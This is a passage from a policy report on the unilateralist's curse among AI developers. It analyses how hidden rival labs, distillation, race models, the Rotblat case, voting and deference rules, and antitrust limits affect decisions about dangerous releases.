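Selling access to a closed model raises N more slowly, because other developers can train their own models on its answers (distillation). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI thought MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) this way. For comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability on to smaller models.

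Even an announcement can affect other developers by showing them that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

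A developer should therefore include the growth in N when it estimates the value of a release. Suppose five developers can take some dangerous step and all use the right acting rate, 0.43. One of them then publishes a tool that makes fifteen more organisations capable of taking it. If all twenty act on 43% of green lights, the chance that somebody takes a bad step rises from 43% to 90% (calculated for this report). Most of the damage comes from a different step that other organisations take later, so the tool may be harmless in itself and its developer may have judged it correctly. If everyone learned of the change and moved to the right rate for twenty, the chance would stay at 43% and the main downside would be a few more missed opportunities.

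Secrecy can keep the number of capable developers, N, down but makes it harder to estimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may have slowed the growth of N, but they also left other developers less able to judge what Anthropic could do.

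Anthropic's disclosure about training had the opposite effect. It gave every developer a better basis for estimating how many others could build a frontier model, and organisations that had thought they couldn't afford to build one learned that they might be able to.

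## Hidden rivals as a reason to go ahead

Hidden actors have mostly appeared so far as a reason for a developer to be more careful. A developer can also use them to justify going ahead with a step it thinks is dangerous:

1. Other developers, including some that nobody knows about, can probably take the step.
2. One of them will take it whatever this developer does.
3. It is better for this developer to take it than for one of them to do so.
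4. This developer should therefore take it.

Nothing here requires the step to be good. A developer could wish that nobody would ever take it and still accept the conclusion.

### How Anthropic has put the argument

Anthropic gives a version of this reasoning in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave. The company calls its work a calculated bet that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

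Anthropic applied similar reasoning in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, which it released on 24 February 2026. The previous policy had committed the company to bringing the risks from its own models down to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic (2026) attributed the change of approach to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

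Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). Zvi, a critic, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

These statements are about competitors in general, and the best-known competitors are public companies. Hidden rivals would extend the argument, because a secret programme could continue even if every known developer agreed to slow down. The possibility of hidden rivals also makes the argument hard to refute, since nobody can prove that no such programme exists.

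If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument is most persuasive when the harm would fall on everyone, whoever caused it, and the rivals are clearly more careless. A careful developer that holds back then gives up its influence over how the technology develops without protecting anyone from the harm.

### When a rival's action changes the answer

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a step has the same value whoever takes it, so a developer's choice makes no difference if a rival is going to act anyway. The third premise therefore requires the step's value to depend on who takes it, a possibility the model leaves out.

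Let s be the chance that a rival takes the step if the developer holds back, and let D be the gain from the developer's being the one who takes it. If all the rivals would hold back, going ahead adds the value of the step, V. If a rival would act, going ahead adds only D. The developer should therefore act if

(1 − s) × E[V | others refrain] + s × D > 0,

where E[V | others refrain] is the expected value of the step, given the developer's own evidence and the others' restraint. If D is zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary rule for the decisive case, however likely a rival is to act, as long as it is not certain.

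Suppose the step has an expected value of −1 and D, the value of being the one to act, is 0.2. The developer should go ahead only if s, the chance that somebody else will act anyway, is above about 83%. If D is 0.05, s must be above about 95%, and if D is 1, s need only be above 50% (calculated for this report). The argument can therefore be right, but it requires much more than the mere possibility that somebody else will act.

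A suspected programme on its own seldom makes s large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one exists and a 30% chance that it would take the step if it did. Then s is 6%, and D would have to be almost 16 times the expected harm. Known rivals also raise s. If each had an independent 16% chance of taking the step, 11 rivals would be needed to push s above five sixths. If their errors correlated at 0.5, even 20 rivals would raise s only to 65% (calculated here).

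Uncertainty about the number of rivals lowers s further. If there are certain to be five rivals, each with a 16% chance of acting, s is 58%. If there are equally likely to be no rivals or ten, the average is still five, but s is only 41% (calculated for this report), because each extra rival adds less to s than the one before. A developer that uses the average number of rivals in this argument will therefore overstate the chance that someone else acts.

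When everyone would see a step being taken, each month in which nobody takes it is also evidence against a hidden rival. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hidden rival is ready to publish a dangerous method, and that such a rival would have a one in three chance of publishing in any month. After six months without publication, the chance that the rival exists falls to 8% (calculated here). Silence is much weaker evidence about steps that others can take in secret, such as training a model.

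### What the developer gains by being the one

D depends on the step. A published method for breaking encryption works equally well whoever publishes it, so D is close to zero and the argument fails. It can matter more who trains and runs a frontier model, because one developer may test its model more thoroughly, guard the weights better or share more of its safety research than another.

Even then, D is easy to overestimate, because being first may not stop the rival. A secret state programme that wants its own model will probably train one whatever a company does, so the choice may be between one dangerous system and two. The company's system could still be worth having if it helped people defend themselves against the state's, but the company would have to argue for that separately.

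Acting early also takes away time to prepare. Suppose a rival would take the step a year from now, D is 0.2 before allowing for the delay, and the extra year of preparation would be worth 0.3. Allowing for the lost year lowers D to −0.1, and no value of s can then justify going ahead with a step whose expected value is negative.

Rivals respond to what a developer does, but the second premise treats their behaviour as fixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed some parts of Anthropic's revised policy but raised the concern that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If going ahead leads a rival to act when it would otherwise have held back, the developer should count the resulting harm against its own decision. Rivals that are already racing may be doing so partly because of the developer's earlier choices.

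### More rivals do not always strengthen the argument

As the number of hidden rivals grows, somebody is more likely to act, but if they all hold back, their restraint is also stronger evidence that the step is bad. E[V | others refrain] therefore falls as s rises, so the argument does not necessarily become stronger with more rivals.

The two-signal model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a good step is worth 1 and a bad one −1, the developer sees a green light, and all its rivals are naive. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how large D must be before the developer should go ahead.

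| Number of rivals | Chance that one acts (s) | Expected value if all hold back | D must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 81% | −0.50 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 92% | −0.93 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 98% | −1.00 | 0.02 |
| 19 | 99.9% | −1.00 | 0.001 |

A second rival weakens the case for going ahead, because the rivals' restraint becomes stronger evidence against it, and this outweighs the higher chance that one of them will act. In larger groups that evidence is already almost as strong as it can get, so further rivals mainly raise the chance that one will act, which strengthens the case.

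How the rivals behave can matter more than how many there are. If nine rivals act on 22% of green lights, the best rate for a group of ten, their restraint exactly cancels the developer's green light, and any positive D is enough to justify going ahead. If the nine undercount the group and act on 43%, D must exceed 0.08. If they are naive, D need only exceed 0.02 (calculated here). A developer that knows only that nine hidden rivals exist cannot tell whether they are a reason to go ahead.

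### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

Rivals can make the same argument, and this can destroy the restraint the correction was meant to produce. At the best shared acting rate, each developer is indifferent between acting on a green light and holding back, so even a small private reason to act is enough to make it go ahead.

If ten developers in the two-signal model each believe that D is 0.1 in their own case, the only shared rule that none of them would want to leave is to act on every green light. Together they then take 94% of bad steps instead of 43%. Even when D is only 0.02, acting freely is each developer's best response if it expects the others to do so, although they can still settle on a cautious rule and act on about 24% of green lights. The cautious rule is no longer stable once D passes about 0.076 (all figures calculated for this report).

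The ten developers cannot all be right about D. If D measures how much safer a developer is than the rivals it would replace, it is negative for the most careless of them. If the ten are equally careful, they more than double the share of bad steps they take, for no benefit.

Estimates of D are subject to a similar curse, because the developer that most overrates its own carefulness has the strongest reason to go ahead. If ten equally careful developers each estimated D with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1, the highest estimate would average 0.15, even though the true value was zero (calculated here). Self-interest would push the estimates higher still, because going ahead usually also makes a company money. A developer that discounts its estimate of the step's value should discount its estimate of D for the same reason.

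One developer may still be much safer than the others. But it needs evidence that would persuade an outsider, and such evidence is harder to find when a rival is hidden, because the developer would have to show that its precautions are better than those of an organisation it can only guess exists.

### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Rotblat went through this argument in 1939. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that the idea of an atomic bomb occurred to him that February. He tried to put it out of his mind but worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples. After Germany overran Poland, he decided to work on a bomb so that Britain could threaten to retaliate if Hitler built one. German scientists had been prominent in the discovery of fission, so s did not look small. D looked enormous because the alternative was a world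 in which only Hitler had the bomb.

Bostrom and colleagues wrote that Rotblat unilaterally triggered Britain's bomb project by confiding in colleagues. This is probably an overstatement. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two other émigré physicists in Britain, were working on the same question without his knowledge and set out their conclusions in a 1940 memorandum. That March, British scientists formed a secret committee on the bomb but did not tell Rotblat because he was not a British citizen. He had worried about hidden rivals in Germany, but he also did not know about these scientists in Britain, who would probably have gone ahead without him.

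Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in early 1944. He soon saw that building a bomb took an immense effort even for the United States, whose industry was untouched by the war, and he concluded that Germany was unlikely to manage it. But he could not rule out a German shortcut, so he stayed. When the feared outcome is bad enough, even a small chance of a hidden rival can support the argument for going ahead long after the main evidence for it has gone.

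Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that he had another reason for doubt that March, when General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

This account may be too simple. Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), wrote in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances of his departure were "far more complicated" than Rotblat later made them sound, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with parts of his story.

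The German threat had faded well before Rotblat reached Los Alamos. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, which draws on the historian Alex Wellerstein, says the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. Their research continued, but never on an industrial scale. British intelligence may have had a hint of this at the time. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, reports that by the summer of 1942 Britain knew that heavy water, which was used in nuclear research, was going from Norway to only two German addresses. This pointed to experimental work, but the article says the British did not share the information with the Americans.

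American leaders, meanwhile, believed that Germany was ahead. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, describes how they learned otherwise. On 25 November 1944 the Alsos Mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the advancing armies, entered Strasbourg and began collecting German physicists' papers. The papers showed that as late as August the Germans had only just begun work on a reactor and had not separated a useful amount of the uranium needed for a bomb. The mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, judged that the Germans were about where the United States had been in 1940.

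Another check followed in December, when the physicist Werner Heisenberg lectured in Zurich. Moe Berg, an American agent, attended with a pistol and instructions to kill Heisenberg if the Germans seemed close to a bomb. Berg decided they were not. Groves was still cautious in March 1945, writing that the Strasbourg evidence tended to confirm that the Germans were behind.

Rotblat therefore left within about a month of the first strong evidence, which suggests that he took his own condition seriously. The project carried on and tested a bomb in July 1945. Its focus had been shifting away from Germany for some time. IEER's *Always the Target* cites fragmentary evidence that senior planners assumed as early as May 1943 that Japan would be the likely target. Rotblat recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives by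 ending the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

The Soviet Union also replaced Germany as the rival. According to Houghton, the Alsos Mission grew after Strasbourg and turned to keeping German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands. A developer that goes ahead because of a suspected rival could guard against such a shift by writing down beforehand what evidence would make it stop. Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

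His fear was mistaken, but his decision in 1939 may still have been right, because he had no access to German plans and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. The case against the wider project is stronger, because it had the means to investigate its rival and continued after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb.

### Information about rivals in a race

Groves wanted to know everything about the German programme while keeping the Germans ignorant of his own. According to Houghton, Groves limited attacks on German nuclear sites partly because they might reveal the American project and prompt the Germans to work harder. A model of AI development suggests that such fears can be justified.

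*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so it is as good as a team's own success when e is 0 and as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

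When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival gains it e times the safety level. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the one case in n that it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

safety level = μ / (e × n),

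up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous, while a high μ makes it safer, because cutting corners then brings little advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows results for four cases, calculated for this report from their formulas.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all teams know everyone's |
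|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak lowers its safety to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. In the model, complete ignorance is never riskier than private knowledge or full openness, but full openness can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67% if everything is public and 78% if each team knows only its own capability (calculated here).

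Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In the last two rows, the risk falls from 3% to 1% because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams.

All three versions assume that the teams know n. In this model, hiding the teams' capabilities can make a race safer, but hiding the number of teams can make it more dangerous. Suppose there are either two teams or ten, with equal odds, that e and μ are both 1, and that nobody knows any capability. If the teams knew their number, the risk would be 50% with two and 90% with ten, or 70% on average. If they do not know it and are interchangeable, each should treat being in the race as evidence that there are ten teams. The same balance then gives a safety level of one sixth and a risk of 83%, whichever number is true. If taking part is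 not evidence about the number, the average risk stays at 70% (all figures worked out here).

These results are little help in deciding whether a developer should enter a race, because no team in the model can decline to take part. Somebody always builds the AI in the model, so the model assumes the second premise of the argument from rivals, and its results can't be evidence for it.

The danger also has a different source, because each team knows exactly how risky its own choices are and accepts the risk in order to win. If enmity is zero, no team has a reason to cut corners, but the unilateralist's curse remains because it comes from honest mistakes about whether a step is good. Real developers may face both problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Sharing evidence about a dangerous step lets well-meaning actors correct one another's errors, but it could also reveal to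 competitors how close they are.

The model also casts doubt on the third premise. When teams know nothing about capabilities, competition drives them all to the same safety level, so it makes no difference to the public which team wins. Each team wants to win because of its own enmity toward the others. A developer that expects to be the careful one therefore has to keep its precautions while its rivals cut theirs, which lowers its chance of winning. If it relaxes them to keep up, it reduces D, the gain that was its reason for going ahead.

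## Rules that work without knowing the number of actors

The reasoning described so far requires a developer to have some belief about N, whether hidden rivals make it more cautious or more willing to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues also proposed rules that settle who may decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor following such a rule can still believe that a step is good, because the rule governs only whether it acts. Some of these rules are count-free, so an actor can follow them without knowing how many others are capable. These rules each need something else in place of N, and a hidden actor can disrupt each one in a different way.

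### One nominated actor decides

Under the simplest rule, the tallest person able to take the step decides and everyone else holds back. Height has nothing to do with good judgement, but the rule ensures that only one person's errors matter. In the two-signal model, the group then errs 25% of the time, whatever its size. Ten actors who know their number and use the best acting rate err 30% of the time, so nominating one actor works better even when the number is known. In the model with normally distributed errors, Bostrom and colleagues found that the rule did almost as well as the best shared threshold for five actors.

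Letting the tallest actor decide ignores everyone else's evidence and gives no protection if that actor is biased. Bostrom and colleagues also thought the rule very unlikely to gain wide acceptance. AI developers would need a more respectable criterion than height. Computing power is an obvious one, but it might give the decision to the company with the most to gain from going ahead.

Instead of N, the actors need a ranking that they all know. If a hidden actor obeys the rule but is taller than every actor it knows of, both it and the tallest visible actor will think the decision is theirs. Suppose there are five visible actors and ten hidden ones, heights are random, and the hidden actors know only of the visible ones. Each hidden actor has a one in six chance of being taller than all five, so an average of 2.7 actors will think the decision is theirs. The group then errs 29% of the time,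 compared with 48% if the ten hidden actors ignore the rule and act on every green light (calculated for this report).

### A majority vote

Under another of Bostrom and colleagues' rules, capable actors promote a majority vote among themselves, accept the result and encourage others to accept it. One wild overestimate cannot carry a vote, because the outcome depends on the actor in the middle. If five labs vote in the two-signal model, they approve a bad step only when at least three of them see a misleading light, which has a probability of

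10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104.

The voters reject a good step as often as they approve a bad one, so their error rate is about 10%. The rate is 16% with three voters and 5% with nine (calculated for this report). Adding voters therefore improves a group's decisions, unlike adding naive actors, which worsens them.

A vote can also justify steps that no actor should take on its own evidence. A single green light does not justify a step whose potential harm is ten times its benefit, but four green lights and one red give odds of 27 to 1 that the step is good. If five labs require four votes in favour, they take 63% of good steps and only 1.6% of bad ones (calculated here). Under the acting-rate rule, they would take no such steps.

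The voters need to communicate, report honestly to one another and commit to accepting the result. They can reach a good judgement without finding every capable actor, since the verdict of five labs is right 90% of the time however many others exist. But the verdict restrains only those who accept it. The table, calculated for this report, shows what happens when naive hidden actors stay outside each arrangement.

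| Rule followed by five visible labs | Error rate with no hidden actors | With one hidden naive actor | With ten hidden naive actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on every green light | 38% | 41% | 49% |
| Each acts on 43% of green lights | 29% | 31% | 48% |
| One nominated lab decides | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 18% | 47% |

Hidden actors worsen the vote's results most because the vote was the most accurate rule without them. With one hidden actor, the visible labs judge the step as well as before, but the hidden actor takes a quarter of the bad steps they reject, so the share of bad steps taken rises from 10% to 33%. Two hidden actors raise the overall error rate to 25%, and with ten, the visible labs' choice of rule hardly matters.

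Knowing the number of outsiders would help the voters only a little, because they need to restrain the outsiders and a better count does not do that. If the voters knew there were two hidden naive actors, they should require four votes out of five, because both outsiders must have seen red whenever the vote matters. This lowers the error rate only from 25% to 23% (calculated here).

A vote is also less reliable when the voters are like-minded. If all five labs see the same light half the time and independent lights otherwise, the vote is wrong 18% of the time, exactly as often as a vote of independent labs with one naive actor outside it (calculated here).

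Publishing the result of the vote could restrain hidden actors that mean well. A rejection by five independent labs favours the step being bad by 8.7 to 1, so a hidden actor whose own evidence favours the step should put the chance that it is good at 26% and hold back. The actor can calculate this without knowing how many other hidden actors there are. If all of them wait for the result and follow it, the error rate returns to 10%. Only an actor whose own evidence is right more than about 90% of the time should override the vote. All these figures were calculated for this report.

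Publishing the result of a vote is not always safe, however. If five labs announced that they had voted against releasing an attack method, everyone would learn that such a method existed. The labs may have to choose between keeping the method's existence secret and warning hidden actors not to release it.

### An imagined majority vote

Actors that cannot communicate could each imagine the vote instead and take the step only if they judge that a majority of capable actors would favour it. Bostrom and colleagues expected this rule to reduce the curse somewhat even if actors predicted the vote poorly, provided the most optimistic actors realised they were unusually optimistic.

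The two-signal model shows how much that proviso matters. An actor that sees green and knows nothing else about the others should expect each of them to see green with a probability of 62.5%. In a group of five, it should put the chance of a majority in favour at 78%. Every actor that sees green therefore expects to win the imagined vote and goes ahead, so the group errs 38% of the time, the same as with no rule (calculated for this report). An actor could avoid this by reasoning from the case in which its own choice is decisive, but that again requires knowing N.

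Much of the curse remains even when actors have good information about one another's opinions. Suppose each of the five actors correctly predicts the majority 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The error rate is then 27%, compared with 10% for a real vote (calculated for this report). A single actor that wrongly predicts a majority in favour is enough to cause the step, and the chance that at least one will do so rises with the number of actors.

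Public statements make these predictions easier. If another laboratory has found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026, it knows that Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to keep their methods private, so it can start its imagined vote with two against publication.

A hidden actor can follow the verdict of an imagined majority without revealing itself, but it could not take part in a real vote and stay hidden. If a secret programme's officials favour the step, however, the visible developers will leave those officials out when they imagine the vote. The greater danger is that the officials will not follow the rule at all.

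### Deferring to laws and institutions

Where a law or custom already prevents people from acting alone, actors can follow it. They need to know what it requires, and it must have authority over everyone capable of acting. For example, after two studies that some people feared would help bioweapons programmes, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on publishing them. These procedures had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues thought that the journals' compliance may have helped to lift the curse. A researcher determined to publish could presumably still have posted a paper online.

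National laws move the problem from labs to governments, because the country most favourable to a step is the most likely to allow it. This can still be an improvement. Suppose ten naive labs are spread over three countries, and each government decides for all the labs in its territory after seeing one light. The ten labs deciding separately would take 94% of bad steps, while the three governments would allow 58% (calculated here). Governments are also easier to count than labs. However, a government can exempt its own secret programme from its laws, and a hidden company may break them if it expects to go unnoticed.

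Actors can create an institution where no suitable one exists. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines. Academic biologists usually have to publish to get credit, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble benefiting from the research while keeping it secret. A company that trains a model for its own use can benefit from it without publishing anything.

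Armstrong argued in 2016 that institutions often keep the curse under control without anyone reasoning about it. His main example was cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the stratosphere, which he thought most cities could afford. He found it very unlikely that one city would start such a project over the world's objections, even though a simple count of the cities able to do it would suggest that one almost certainly would. His reason was that countries usually deal with problems like pollution through long negotiations, which continue until the powerful accept the result, at least grudgingly, and the remaining objectors are few and weak enough to overrule. The negotiators also share information and compare their estimates. Armstrong linked this to the philosopher Edmund Burke's view that traditions and institutions hold a collective wisdom, though he thought one need not accept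 that view to see that institutions adapt to past problems.

This adaptation explains his exceptions. Institutions learn little from disasters that almost never happen, which he called tail risks. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them responded to critics by relying on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Those methods suited ordinary research, but nobody had designed them for the small chance of a pandemic. With few past cases to learn from, people have to rely on models, and Armstrong expected their conclusions to differ widely, which makes the curse worse. He also pointed to leaded petrol. Governments of the 1920s were poor at regulating pollution, so there was nothing to catch a dangerous mistake by its designer. His last exception was new technologies, which seldom have good regulation in advance.

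His cooling example also depends on the city having to keep spraying in full view of governments with the power to stop it. That condition is often missing in AI, where a laboratory can publish model weights before anybody knows it has them. Institutions can overrule an objector without knowing how many others there are, but only if they find out in time.

### Allowing only publicly known actors to act

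Another rule that works without knowing the number of actors bars anyone from taking a step unless they are publicly known to be capable of it. The visible developers know how many of them there are, so they can use any rule they like among themselves. If five visible labs vote and every hidden actor refrains from the step, the error rate is 10%, even if there are a hundred hidden actors.

The rule is demanding for hidden actors, who must abstain however good their evidence looks. A well-meaning hidden actor often has reason to abstain anyway, for example when the visible developers have already corrected for one another or have published a vote against the step. Abstaining is a mistake if the visible developers are too cautious, or if the hidden actor has much better evidence than they do. A state programme with classified information might believe, rightly or wrongly, that it has such evidence.

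Some of the others might cooperate out of self-interest. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that nations might be encouraged to defer to a vote if any nation that would ignore the result were excluded. Similarly, a hidden company could gain a say over its rivals' releases by declaring itself and accepting the group's decisions. Governments could also penalize anyone who acts without declaring a capability, but only if they can trace the actor. Companies that host models could refuse anonymous ones. Under that policy, OpenRouter would not have listed Ox Alpha until Z.ai identified itself.

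These incentives would have little effect on a secret state programme. It may value secrecy more than a vote, it can usually ignore its own country's penalties, and it does not need a hosting company for a model that it uses internally. Other governments could threaten to respond if they discovered the programme, but this would deter it only if it thought discovery was likely. The rule is therefore most useful for public steps by companies.

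A duty to be publicly known also has a cost, because announcing a capability can help others to reach it.

### Legal obstacles to talks between known developers

The five labs in the vote are free to talk, but real developers compete, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

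Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting the work. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly supported Amodei's proposals that day.

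Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's remarks about a waiver. Developers therefore risk giving plaintiffs evidence if they publicly explain their restraint in order to warn hidden actors.

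*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object if each company decides to slow down by itself. However, a developer that corrects for the unilateralist's curse by raising its own threshold needs an estimate of N, the number of capable developers, while developers that vote on a step can judge it well without one. If the plaintiffs win, companies will find it harder to use voting.

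In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, reports that most antitrust specialists who answered its question opposed a special exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would currently challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another doubted that regulators could weigh safety against lost competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The court rejected the engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids led to dangerous work.

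A vote on one dangerous step is easier to defend than a general slowdown. If five companies agree not to publish an attack method, they give up little competition, but an agreement to train models more slowly may deprive customers of better products. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argued that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and described several existing routes with different degrees of protection. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on cryptography less than three months after the subscribers sued, which suggests that the suit has not stopped all such cooperation.

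A formal antitrust exemption has powerful opponents. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt in Congress to create one. But Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning it would protect them from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, although they wanted safety talks to go ahead and proposed a structure for them.

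The model behind the voting rule assumes that labs vote according to their evidence about the common good. But a leading lab may vote against a rival's release to protect its own sales, and a group of established companies could reject good steps because newcomers would benefit from them.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The agreed measures could catch mistakes inside each company, but they do not give the signatories a vote on one another's releases.

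### A testing framework with unpublished terms

The government's voluntary programme for testing models before release could become an institution that developers defer to. In August 2026 leading companies agreed to its terms at a White House meeting, but the administration decided not to publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that outsiders do not know the thresholds, the models covered or the "trusted partners" that get early access. The tests that decide which models qualify may be classified, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision.

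A developer cannot defer to rules it has not seen. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. A small or unannounced laboratory that wants to behave well therefore cannot tell what the government expects of it. Smaller laboratories also complained that the arrangement might favour the large ones.

Semafor carried a more sympathetic view, that there may be little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the government has good reason to keep what it learns about offensive hacking to itself. That is a reason to keep test results secret, but a weaker reason to keep secret which models a developer should submit, since hidden actors need that information to comply.

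The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, according to Nolan's sources. Nobody can reverse the release of these models, and many of them come from Chinese companies that an American programme would struggle to reach. Even if every leading American company complies, the programme may not restrain the actors most able to make a permanent mistake.

Legislation could close some of these gaps, because a published law applies to every company in its territory, including those that nobody has counted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors. He wrote that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI. He gave no figure, but such a law would not need one. Foreign laboratories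 would still be free to act. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China, and he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help them respond to a mistake, but it would not give either government a say in whether the other takes a risky step.
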